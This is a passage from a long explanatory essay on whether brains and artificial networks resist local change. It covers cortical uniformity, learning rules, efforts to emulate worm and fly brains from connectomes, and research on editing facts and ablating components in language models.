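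Thirty processes form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Studying them all would be a lot of work, but far less than studying the half a million or so pairs formed by a thousand possible changes. So researchers may still be able to understand mutually dependent processes if there are few of them. However, Marblestone's estimate was a hunch, and a short list would help less if each process changed its role with context, as Pessoa believes brain regions do.

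Marblestone also distinguished three possibilities: cortical areas might perform the same computation on their inputs, change their connections by the same learning rule, or only exchange signals in the same format. He thought a shared format was the most plausible and a shared computation the least. He had recently written an essay against cortical uniformity with Gary Marcus and Tom Dean, and he suspected that cortical areas were like hands and feet, which develop from related genetic programs but differ in useful ways.

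He has since moved closer to Byrnes. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he treats the cortex as a general learning machine and locates much of the brain's evolved sophistication in the signals that train it. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. If mammals have many more such signals, the learning rule could be simple even though a full specification of the human mind would be long. An engineer who copied only the rule would still have to decide what the system should learn.

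### How uniform is the cortex?

The column has not fared well as a universal building block. Haueis and Margulies (2026) explain in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that it was supposed to be a distinct anatomical unit that performs the same computation throughout the neocortex. *Columnar connectome* still defends columns as functional units, on the grounds that the neurons in a column share a preference and respond together. But Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who reviewed the evidence 50 years after Mountcastle's discovery, came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

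Comparisons between animals support their doubts. Rodents lack columns for the angles of edges, and *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* reports that researchers have found no difference in sharpness of vision between animals with and without columns. Many mammals have alternating columns for the left and right eyes. But tree shrews have none, and in squirrel monkeys they vary even within one animal, according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Dale Purves and his colleagues, who concluded that columns are "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation".

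None of this refutes the idea of a common learning algorithm. If columns are a by-product of how synapses form, cortical areas may instead share the rules of synapse formation.

Differences between cells are a more direct problem. Most of the cortex has three to six layers, and its neurons vary in density and shape. Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared gene activity in the visual cortex of mice with that in ALM, the frontal area that plans licking. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one area. Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2021) later sampled the entire mouse cortex, including the areas in between, and found that many of these differences were gradual.

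Byrnes treats such differences as settings of a single algorithm. In *My computational framework for the brain*, he points out that whether a learner should expect a pattern it has seen only twice to occur again depends on how regular its inputs are, so areas that handle sights and areas that control movements may need different settings. He also argues that gradual transitions between types of cortex would make little sense if they ran unrelated algorithms, since a series of small changes can't turn one algorithm into an unrelated one and keep it working at every step. This is reasonable, but it makes uniformity difficult to refute, because a critic can describe almost any difference as a different algorithm and Byrnes can describe it as a different setting. It would be fairer to test whether a researcher who fully understood one area could use a short list of changed settings to predict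 how another learns, though nobody can make such predictions yet.

A skill can occupy a consistent place in the brain without having evolved, so the consistent specialisation of people's brains is weaker evidence for innate modules than it seems. Written words activate roughly the same part of the left visual cortex in readers of different scripts, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children before and after they learned to read, and could predict from each child's brain connections at age five where the word area would form. Face recognition is a more plausible candidate for an innate module, but monkeys that Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas. Genes probably help to fix locations by laying down the main connections. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility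 of Sensory Circuitry* describes the early cortex as a sheet with common features throughout, which genes and neural activity then divide into areas.

Marblestone remarked in 2016 that nobody had a detailed wiring map spanning several cortical areas. One appeared in 2025. Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* describes how researchers recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched films. They cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used AI to reconstruct the cells. The map covers parts of the primary visual cortex and of several higher visual areas, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses.

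Two analyses of this map give uniformity modest support. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect than the closeness of their fibres would predict, both within areas and between them. Artificial networks trained on a simple classification task developed the same pattern. Marissa Weis and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes of more than 30,000 excitatory neurons and found that they mostly varied continuously, with few distinct types. The areas differed most clearly in layer 4, which receives much of the input from the thalamus. But the map covers only visual areas in one mouse, so it can't show whether areas for planning follow the same rule as areas for vision.

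Other evidence points to more than one system. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* that mammals with a relatively large limbic system, which includes the hippocampus, tend to have a relatively small neocortex. They explain this with two computational systems.

### A candidate for the rule

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) claims to have identified a common learning rule for the cortex. He thinks the cortex constantly predicts what will happen next and adjusts its synapses to reduce the error, in a way that approximates backpropagation.

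In O'Reilly's account, each cycle lasts about 200 milliseconds. First, many fairly weak connections from the cortex produce a prediction in part of the thalamus. Then a few very strong connections from lower cortical areas impose a pattern representing what happened. The thalamus sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, so no neuron has to represent the error. The error is the change in activity between the first half of the cycle and the second.

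A simple version of the rule is

change in strength ∝ *x*₂*y*₂ − *x*₁*y*₁,

where *x* and *y* are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and the subscripts stand for the two halves of the cycle. Two enzymes that respond to calcium could carry out the subtraction. One would strengthen the synapse and respond quickly, so it would mostly reflect the outcome, while the other would weaken the synapse and respond slowly, so it would retain more of the prediction.

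Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation fire at 25 or 50 Hz in each half of the cycle. The table compares their results with the predictions of the rule above and of a simple version of Hebbian learning, in which synapses strengthen according to how active both neurons are together. The predictions use firing rates in units of 25 Hz.

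| Firing rate in each half | Simple Hebbian rule, *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ | O'Reilly's rule, *x*₂*y*₂ − *x*₁*y*₁ | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 5 | 3 | Stronger |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | 5 | −3 | Weaker |
| 25 Hz throughout | 2 | 0 | No net change |
| 50 Hz throughout | 8 | 0 | No net change |

The last row is the most informative because the synapses with the most activity did not strengthen. The experiment is good evidence that a synapse can respond to a change in activity. It doesn't show that predictions and outcomes produce such changes in a living cortex, or that the error reaches the right synapses across several areas.

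O'Reilly argues that no other theory is adequate, partly because nothing else trains artificial networks as well as backpropagation. Backpropagation is therefore a sensible place to start, but evolution may have found a method that engineers haven't. Theories also differ on how a brain might approximate backpropagation. Michalowski (2026), in *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, describes MIT work in which mice learned to control a display with the activity of a few of their own neurons. Signals in the outer branches of each neuron depended on whether the task required that neuron to become more or less active. This supports error-driven learning, though separate teaching signals fit some of the rival theories better than O'Reilly's.

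Even O'Reilly doesn't think one rule does everything. He describes a second, faster mechanism in the hippocampus and in the output neurons of the cortex, which can link events several seconds apart. He also notes that dopamine guides learning in the basal ganglia. His account is closer to Marblestone's short list than to a single algorithm. His main rule can be written on one line, but in a brain it works only if the thalamus, several layers of cortex and two enzymes all act with the right timing. A drug or mutation that altered one of them could disrupt the rule, whereas a programmer could change the rule in software without dealing with any of this biology.

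## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Someone might be able to reproduce a brain in software without knowing its learning rule or anything else about how it works as a whole. They could measure every neuron and connection, work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and simulate them all together on a computer. The result would be an emulation, a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour from its measured components. If this works, the interdependence view could be right about brains and people could still copy one, because they would reproduce the interactions between its parts without having to understand what those interactions do together.

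### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that a brain can be copied without being understood, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson says that a brain's main function is to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of state, and that brains evolved to do this robustly and efficiently. He therefore expects the physical variables that carry signals to be largely isolated from the far more numerous other variables in the brain. Most signals also seem to be spikes, brief electrical pulses that are easy to identify. Researchers should eventually be able to read the relevant state of each cell from a detailed scan. Since a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, Hanson concludes that emulating the cells is enough to emulate the brain.

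This is a claim of near-decomposability, which Simon illustrated with a building whose rooms are separated by thick walls. Hanson's division is between the signals and the rest of the cell's chemistry, rather than between brain regions, so his claim allows neurons to depend on one another to any degree.

Hanson's evidence is that engineers have already built useful artificial ears and eyes. But a cochlear implant works partly because the rest of the brain learns to interpret its crude signals, and a copied brain has no healthy brain around it to make up for the copier's mistakes. Thompson's evolved circuit also suggests that selection doesn't always isolate signals, since some of its cells seem to have influenced others through the power supply. However, that circuit evolved in a narrow range of temperatures, whereas brains have had to keep working through fever, hunger and injury, so Hanson's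 premise is more plausible for brains than for the circuit.

Strong dependence between neurons could still make copying harder by magnifying measurement errors. In the earlier system of two pairs of variables, *c* is the strength of the links between the pairs. The table shows how far a copy's response to a push on *a*₁ falls short of the original's if the copier measures *c* 2% too low and everything else perfectly.

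| True value of *c* | Error in *a*₁ + *a*₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03% too low |
| 0.2 | 7% too low |
| 0.24 | 32% too low |

Real nervous systems tolerate a lot of variation. For example, crabs whose neurons have very different conductances can produce the same rhythm. But this tolerance depends partly on neurons continually readjusting, so a copy would need to reproduce that readjustment to be equally tolerant.

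### Three mechanisms that a wiring diagram leaves out

Byrnes and Hanson agree that the first step is to map a human connectome and collect as much other data as possible, but they disagree about what comes next. Byrnes thinks researchers would have to work out what the parts are for, then go back and measure whatever the scan had missed. If they skipped this, they would have a program made of entries such as "neuron 782384364", each with a list of properties and connections. Byrnes doubts that such a program would behave like a brain, and gives eight examples to explain why.

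While young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire a burst together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so for years nobody knew how they fired in sync. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem, says the explanation took twenty years to develop.

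Oxytocin neurons communicate through their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Oxytocin released from the dendrites into the surrounding fluid excites neighbouring oxytocin neurons, which can then release more. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, which restrain the activity by weakening signals arriving from elsewhere. In a 2008 computer model, these two effects were enough to make a population of cells burst together. Oxytocin release from dendrites does not simply follow the cell's spikes, so someone trying to copy the brain by recording every spike and mapping every synapse would still miss the process that synchronises the cells.

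Another example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something unfamiliar and becomes ill a few hours later avoids that food afterwards, so its brain must keep a record of the taste until the illness begins. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely candidate for this record in the insular cortex, which handles taste. Fifteen to 30 minutes after an animal encounters a new taste, two chemical changes begin in neurons there. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. Nausea signals presumably act on neurons that are still in this altered state.

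A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would see the same neuron respond differently to the same input, for no visible reason. Byrnes admits that nobody would much mind if an emulated person lacked taste aversions. But he suspects that other slow changes matter more, since people seem to find it easier to use an idea they were thinking about three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday.

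Receptors are the most general example. When a chemical signal reaches an ionotropic receptor, a channel opens and ions flow into or out of the neuron at once, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead activates other molecules inside the cell. These may switch on enzymes, which alter further proteins, and some effects can reach the nucleus and change which genes are active. Depending on the receptor and what else is in the cell, this cascade may change how easily the neuron fires, how its synapses change with learning or which signalling chemicals it makes, and the effect may last for seconds or for days. Byrnes thinks anyone copying a brain would have to work out these cascades by experiment for every type of neuron that has them.

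The three examples undermine Hanson's hope that signals are easy to recognise. If the relevant variables include hormones in the fluid between cells, chemical changes that last eight hours and the activity of genes, someone copying a brain cannot identify them all by looking for spikes. The examples do not refute his principle that signals are isolated from everything else, because all three involve signals.

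### How would a copier know what was missing?

Byrnes's other examples include a synapse in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two, one of which sends signals from its dendrites. Some neurons may also store information in the nucleus through lasting changes in gene activity. Byrnes doesn't think this is the main way people learn, but he doubts that someone copying a brain could ignore it. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, have daily rhythms of gene activity that affect when an animal moves. He also cites the stomatogastric ganglion and a long dispute over how simple circuits detect motion. According to a book he quotes but says he has not checked, two rival models had lasted half a century, and even a 2017 wiring diagram of the circuit in flies did not settle which was right.

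He uses the odd synapse to argue against the idea that copying a brain must be easier than understanding it because brains build many different machines from a few kinds of component. If there are hundreds or thousands of odd components, describing them all could take as much work as understanding the machines. He thinks there can't be more than a few thousand machines, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. But genes also specify the components, so the gene count limits both jobs and doesn't show which is smaller.

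His strongest argument is that when a simulated circuit behaves differently from the real one, researchers who don't know what the circuit is for won't know how to fix the model. If they do know, they can ask whether a missing ingredient, such as gene activity, matters for that purpose, and perhaps find a simple substitute. Without this knowledge, they also can't tell when the model matches the data closely enough, because they don't know which features of the activity the rest of the brain relies on. The oxytocin researchers at least knew that they were trying to explain a pulse every few minutes.

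Someone who copies a brain without understanding it can still partly check the copy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recommend testing a model against recordings that were not used to build it, and against what happens when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off. Neither test requires a theory of what the neurons are for. If the predictions fail after one group of cells is silenced, the modeller also learns roughly where to look for the error. This works only if someone can record and disturb enough of the brain, and it doesn't tell the modeller how accurate the model needs to be.

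### Training a copy from the outside

A third route avoids both the molecular detail and the theory. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes one such plan, which a workshop group called "lo-fi uploading". Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record a mouse in great detail, and train an artificial network to control a simulated mouse in the same way. They would then train another network to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. The idea is that enough information about a system's inputs and outputs indirectly reveals much of the computation between them.

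Zanichelli and colleagues would call the first network a simulation. They define a simulation as something that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as something that does so through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The commenter's plan adds brain scans, which are meant to capture some of the information missing from behaviour, but nobody has shown that a network can read an individual's memories from a scan.

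Modellers can also train networks on recordings of neural activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) combined recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict the neurons' next activity. The predictions held up for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, which suggests that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take some 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. In larval zebrafish, a network trained on recordings of about 70,000 neurons also predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help, though this was only one early attempt.

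### Why the worm's connectome was not enough

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. The worm is therefore the obvious test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to copy a brain. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does.

One reason is that the map omits many of the signals between neurons. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift between neurons that share no synapse. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, and many of the fast effects depended on the release of packets that typically contain neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no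 simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

The map also shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how each responds to its inputs. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a small fraction of the worm's neurons. They think most of the worm's neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so Hanson's point about easily identified signals hardly applies to them. Up to 40% or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even though worms are famous for being alike. The original map combined several animals, so it doesn't show the connections of any particular worm. If worms with such different connections behave alike, many of the differences may not matter, but the map doesn't show which ones do.

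Modellers have had to guess or fit the missing values. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but in its main model information ran only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, also sends information from the body back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. The researchers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from five types of cell and estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons. They searched for synapse values that reproduced recorded activity, so the model matches those recordings partly because it was fitted to them.

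The failure to copy the worm is decent evidence that a connectome alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence against copying without understanding, because nobody has yet collected the measurements the plan requires. The largest recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to measure how it responds to its inputs, and they expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

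### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly gives Hanson better support. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly using little more than the connectome. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and used software predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Each neuron follows

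d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T* and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/τ,

where *v* is its voltage, *v*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it is currently receiving. The constants *T* and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. Each spike from another neuron raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes arrive together through about 160 excitatory synapses. The figure of 0.275 was the only one the researchers adjusted.

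They concentrated on the reflex that makes a hungry fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one simulation out of a hundred, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. The table compares other predictions with experiments on living flies.

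| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten will extend the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five types known to be necessary will weaken the response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types will, or will not, lift the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of six cell types will weaken the response to water | 5 of 6 |

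Of the 164 predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions come from one screen in which only 14 cell types moved the proboscis. A model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87% on that screen. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% without that screen.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, even though the synapse counts are similar, and recordings confirmed this. The model also predicted, and experiments confirmed, that a type of taste neuron previously thought to attract flies would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar.

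The model's failures are just as informative. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not the simulated one. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that promotes feeding, so in a real fly Phantom probably works by stopping the second neuron from inhibiting the third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to remove. The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea. The researchers suspected that Usnea used neuropeptides, and when they disrupted a gene needed to make them, the effect was the same as silencing the neuron.

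So crude copies of neurons reproduced much of two simple reflexes, which suggests that a model of these reflexes can leave out a lot of the cell's chemistry. But Shiu and his colleagues noticed and diagnosed the errors because years of experiments had established what the neurons do, as we would expect from Byrnes's argument. The fly may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex more depends on learning.

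### A virtual fly goes viral

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. A video showed the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company presented this as a complete brain emulation producing several behaviours. The announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, said the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but that figure matches only the screen of 106 cell types.

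Eon Systems soon published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in certain sensory neurons, updates the simulated brain, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands to the body. One pair of neuron types controls turning, another type controls speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly the brain's activity affects the body, and described the simulated visual activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on behaviour. The team compared the arrangement to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

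The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that this body hides the brain's mistakes. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, says the walking controllers can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation thinks a convincing test has to compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular.

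Most of this is consistent with the company's own account, which says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is sufficient to recover a fly's full behaviour. The simulated brain did contribute something, since it determined when the fly turned, groomed or ate. But those reflexes were largely the ones Shiu and his colleagues had already tested without a body, so the lifelike walking added little evidence about the brain. (Shiu now works at Eon and co-wrote the 2025 emulation report. Its web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that he owns shares in the company.)

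### The worm that walked like a fly

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) then showed that lifelike movement can prove little. The researchers gave a simulated fly body the brain of a worm. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They left the worm's connections unchanged and trained only the artificial network. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusted the network through trial and error to raise a score based on how closely the legs followed the movements of real flies.

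The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six, and the trained network must have supplied most of the skill. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain, but they didn't test this, as a reviewer for the journal *eLife* complained. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm. Either way, the experiment shows that realistic walking doesn't imply a realistic brain. It doesn't directly test Eon's fly, whose creators set the link between brain and body by hand and did not train it this way.

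The same reviewer asked how anyone would have spotted the problem if the researchers had used a fly brain and believed in the model. One way is to shuffle the connections and see whether the fly still walks just as well. If it does, its walking does not depend on the specific wiring. When Shiu and his colleagues shuffled the connections, the feeding reflex almost disappeared, but Eon's account describes no such check on the fly in the video.

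The problem became more pressing in September 2026, when researchers published the complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons of any brain map so far. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Within days people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not use the connectome for every step from sensation to movement. The creator of the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one track and could not play others.

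More careful work has started to model the connections between brain and body. At a conference in November 2026, a team at the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that connects each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons they send signals to. China Science Daily (2026) reports that when the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, some of its descending neurons showed patterns like those in living flies. This is evidence about the model's internal activity, which a video of walking can't provide.

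A copy can also help people understand the original. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the wiring of the nerve cord and activated its descending neurons one type at a time. The type that drove the leg motor neurons most rhythmically was already known to make flies walk. The researchers then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached a minimal circuit that still produced a rhythm, with two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron. They could explain how this circuit worked, though they could not explain the full simulation they started with. Hanson's and Byrnes's routes may therefore be closer than either suggests, at least when researchers know what behaviour to look for.

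### Larger brains

The table shows how quickly the available data decrease as animals get larger. It draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, but the fly entry uses newer data from Januszewski and Jain.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete, from several worms | About half of them at once |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including nerve cord | Complete, both sexes | Large parts of the brain, but not every cell |
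| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | 70–80% of the brain, about once a second |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million, about 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | Small samples from patients |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill one to three billion terabytes. AI is reducing the human labour required, so the price will probably keep falling.

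Recording brain activity is harder to scale up than mapping wiring. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and take years to photograph it, but they have to record from a living one while it works, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect wiring maps of large brains long before anyone can record most of their cells. They propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then using the results to fill in the missing properties of mammalian neurons. This would be partial reverse engineering, since researchers would have to understand how cells work but not what each circuit is for.

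Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies would hold for people. Researchers could check them against recordings from parts of a mouse's brain, but a human emulation would contain billions of neurons that nobody had recorded. If it behaved strangely, its makers would have to decide whether the scan was bad, the model lacked a chemical, or the original person was confused and had been copied accurately.

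## Do artificial neural networks resist local change?

Researchers can read every variable in a trained artificial neural network, change any of them, and run the same input again to see what happens. If interdependence makes a system resist local change, the resistance should therefore be easier to see in these networks than in any brain. An engineer can make local changes to the numbers a network has learned or to the procedure that trains it, and the results are quite different.

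### Editing one fact

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in such a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. ROME treats one matrix of weights, *W*, as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", earlier layers produce a pattern of activity *k*, the key. The matrix turns the key into an output, *Wk*, which helps later layers arrive at "Paris". ROME searches for a different output, *v*, that would lead to "Madrid", and then replaces the matrix with

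*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*),

where *u* is a version of the key, adjusted to overlap as little as possible with the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the lookup now returns the new answer. For any other key *q*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*q* / *u*ᵀ*k*. A key that overlaps with *u* a tenth as much as *k* does gets a tenth of the shift, so the edit is perfectly local only if the other keys don't overlap with *u* at all.

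Editing one fact in a model's weights often fails to change other facts that depend on it. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) edited facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on them, such as who the prime minister's spouse is. The edited models usually recalled the new fact but did very badly on the follow-up questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that models handled such consequences better when researchers stated the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. The models could therefore draw at least some of the conclusions, but changing an entry in one matrix didn't lead them to do so.

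Editing one fact can also change a model's answers about unrelated facts. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before asking for Barack Obama's birthplace, the model could answer "Rome." Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) made long series of edits and found that models gradually forgot the earlier ones and got worse at unrelated tasks, then their performance collapsed abruptly.

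Gupta's group traced some of this damage, the occasional cases in which a single ROME edit wrecked a model, to an inconsistency in the software. Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2024) reduced the damage from long series of edits by allowing only changes that barely affect the outputs for a large sample of other keys. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the interference, but not all of it.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

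Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the words that name the subject until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time. If restoring one place brought the answer back, the fact seemed to be stored there.

But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the results of tracing were almost useless for choosing where to edit. Edits to fairly early layers worked well even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. The running total helps to explain how this is possible. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 units in favour of "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units in favour of "Madrid" outweighs them, although nothing in layer 15 has changed. An edit can therefore work away from the layer that tracing identifies, as long as the new information overrides what that layer carries.

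However, overriding a fact may leave the old one in the network. Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that retrieve facts about a subject, rather than those that turn the facts into an answer. When they trained only the retrieving components, the changes held up better when questions were reworded and were harder to reverse by further training. Hase's result is therefore good evidence against using causal tracing to guide editing, but weaker evidence against trying to locate facts in general. Similarly, if silencing a brain region impairs a skill, that region is not necessarily the place to improve it.

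Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports a more ambitious experiment in which MIT researchers tried to edit a small model's ability at maths. They used GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to rewrite about 130,000 of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or about 0.016% of them. The small model's score on a test of 500 competition maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) suggests that the edit removed a fault that was hiding an existing ability. The small model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33% afterwards. With its long reasoning mode switched off, the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52%. Astra's best edit to another small model, which rarely gets stuck in loops, raised that model's score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Still, a small change to the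 first model produced a large benefit without retraining.

### Compensation without adjustment

Researchers often study a network by ablation, which means disabling a component to see what it does. The results can be misleading because other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer, a layer that moves information between words, made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a common technique that disables random components during training and would have rewarded spare capacity. The layers were still fairly loosely coupled, since disabling one affected only a few of the later ones.

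Part of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before a model produces its answer, it adjusts the running total to a standard size. Suppose removing a component shrinks the total from 100 units to 98. The model then multiplies everything left by about 1.02. If the removed component contributed 3 units to the right answer and the others contributed 50, the others now contribute 51, which replaces a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a component's direct effect on average, though the figure varied a lot between cases.

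The rest looked like backup components switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models that had to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit to the verdict followed a straight line,

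*E* = *b* + *g*λ,

where *b* and *g* are constants for that unit. Suppose *b* is 1 and *g* is −3. In the normal model, the unit contributes −2, so it opposes the correct verdict. Once the signal has gone, it contributes 1. A researcher who compares only these two cases will see a unit come to the rescue, but the unit has followed the same rule throughout.

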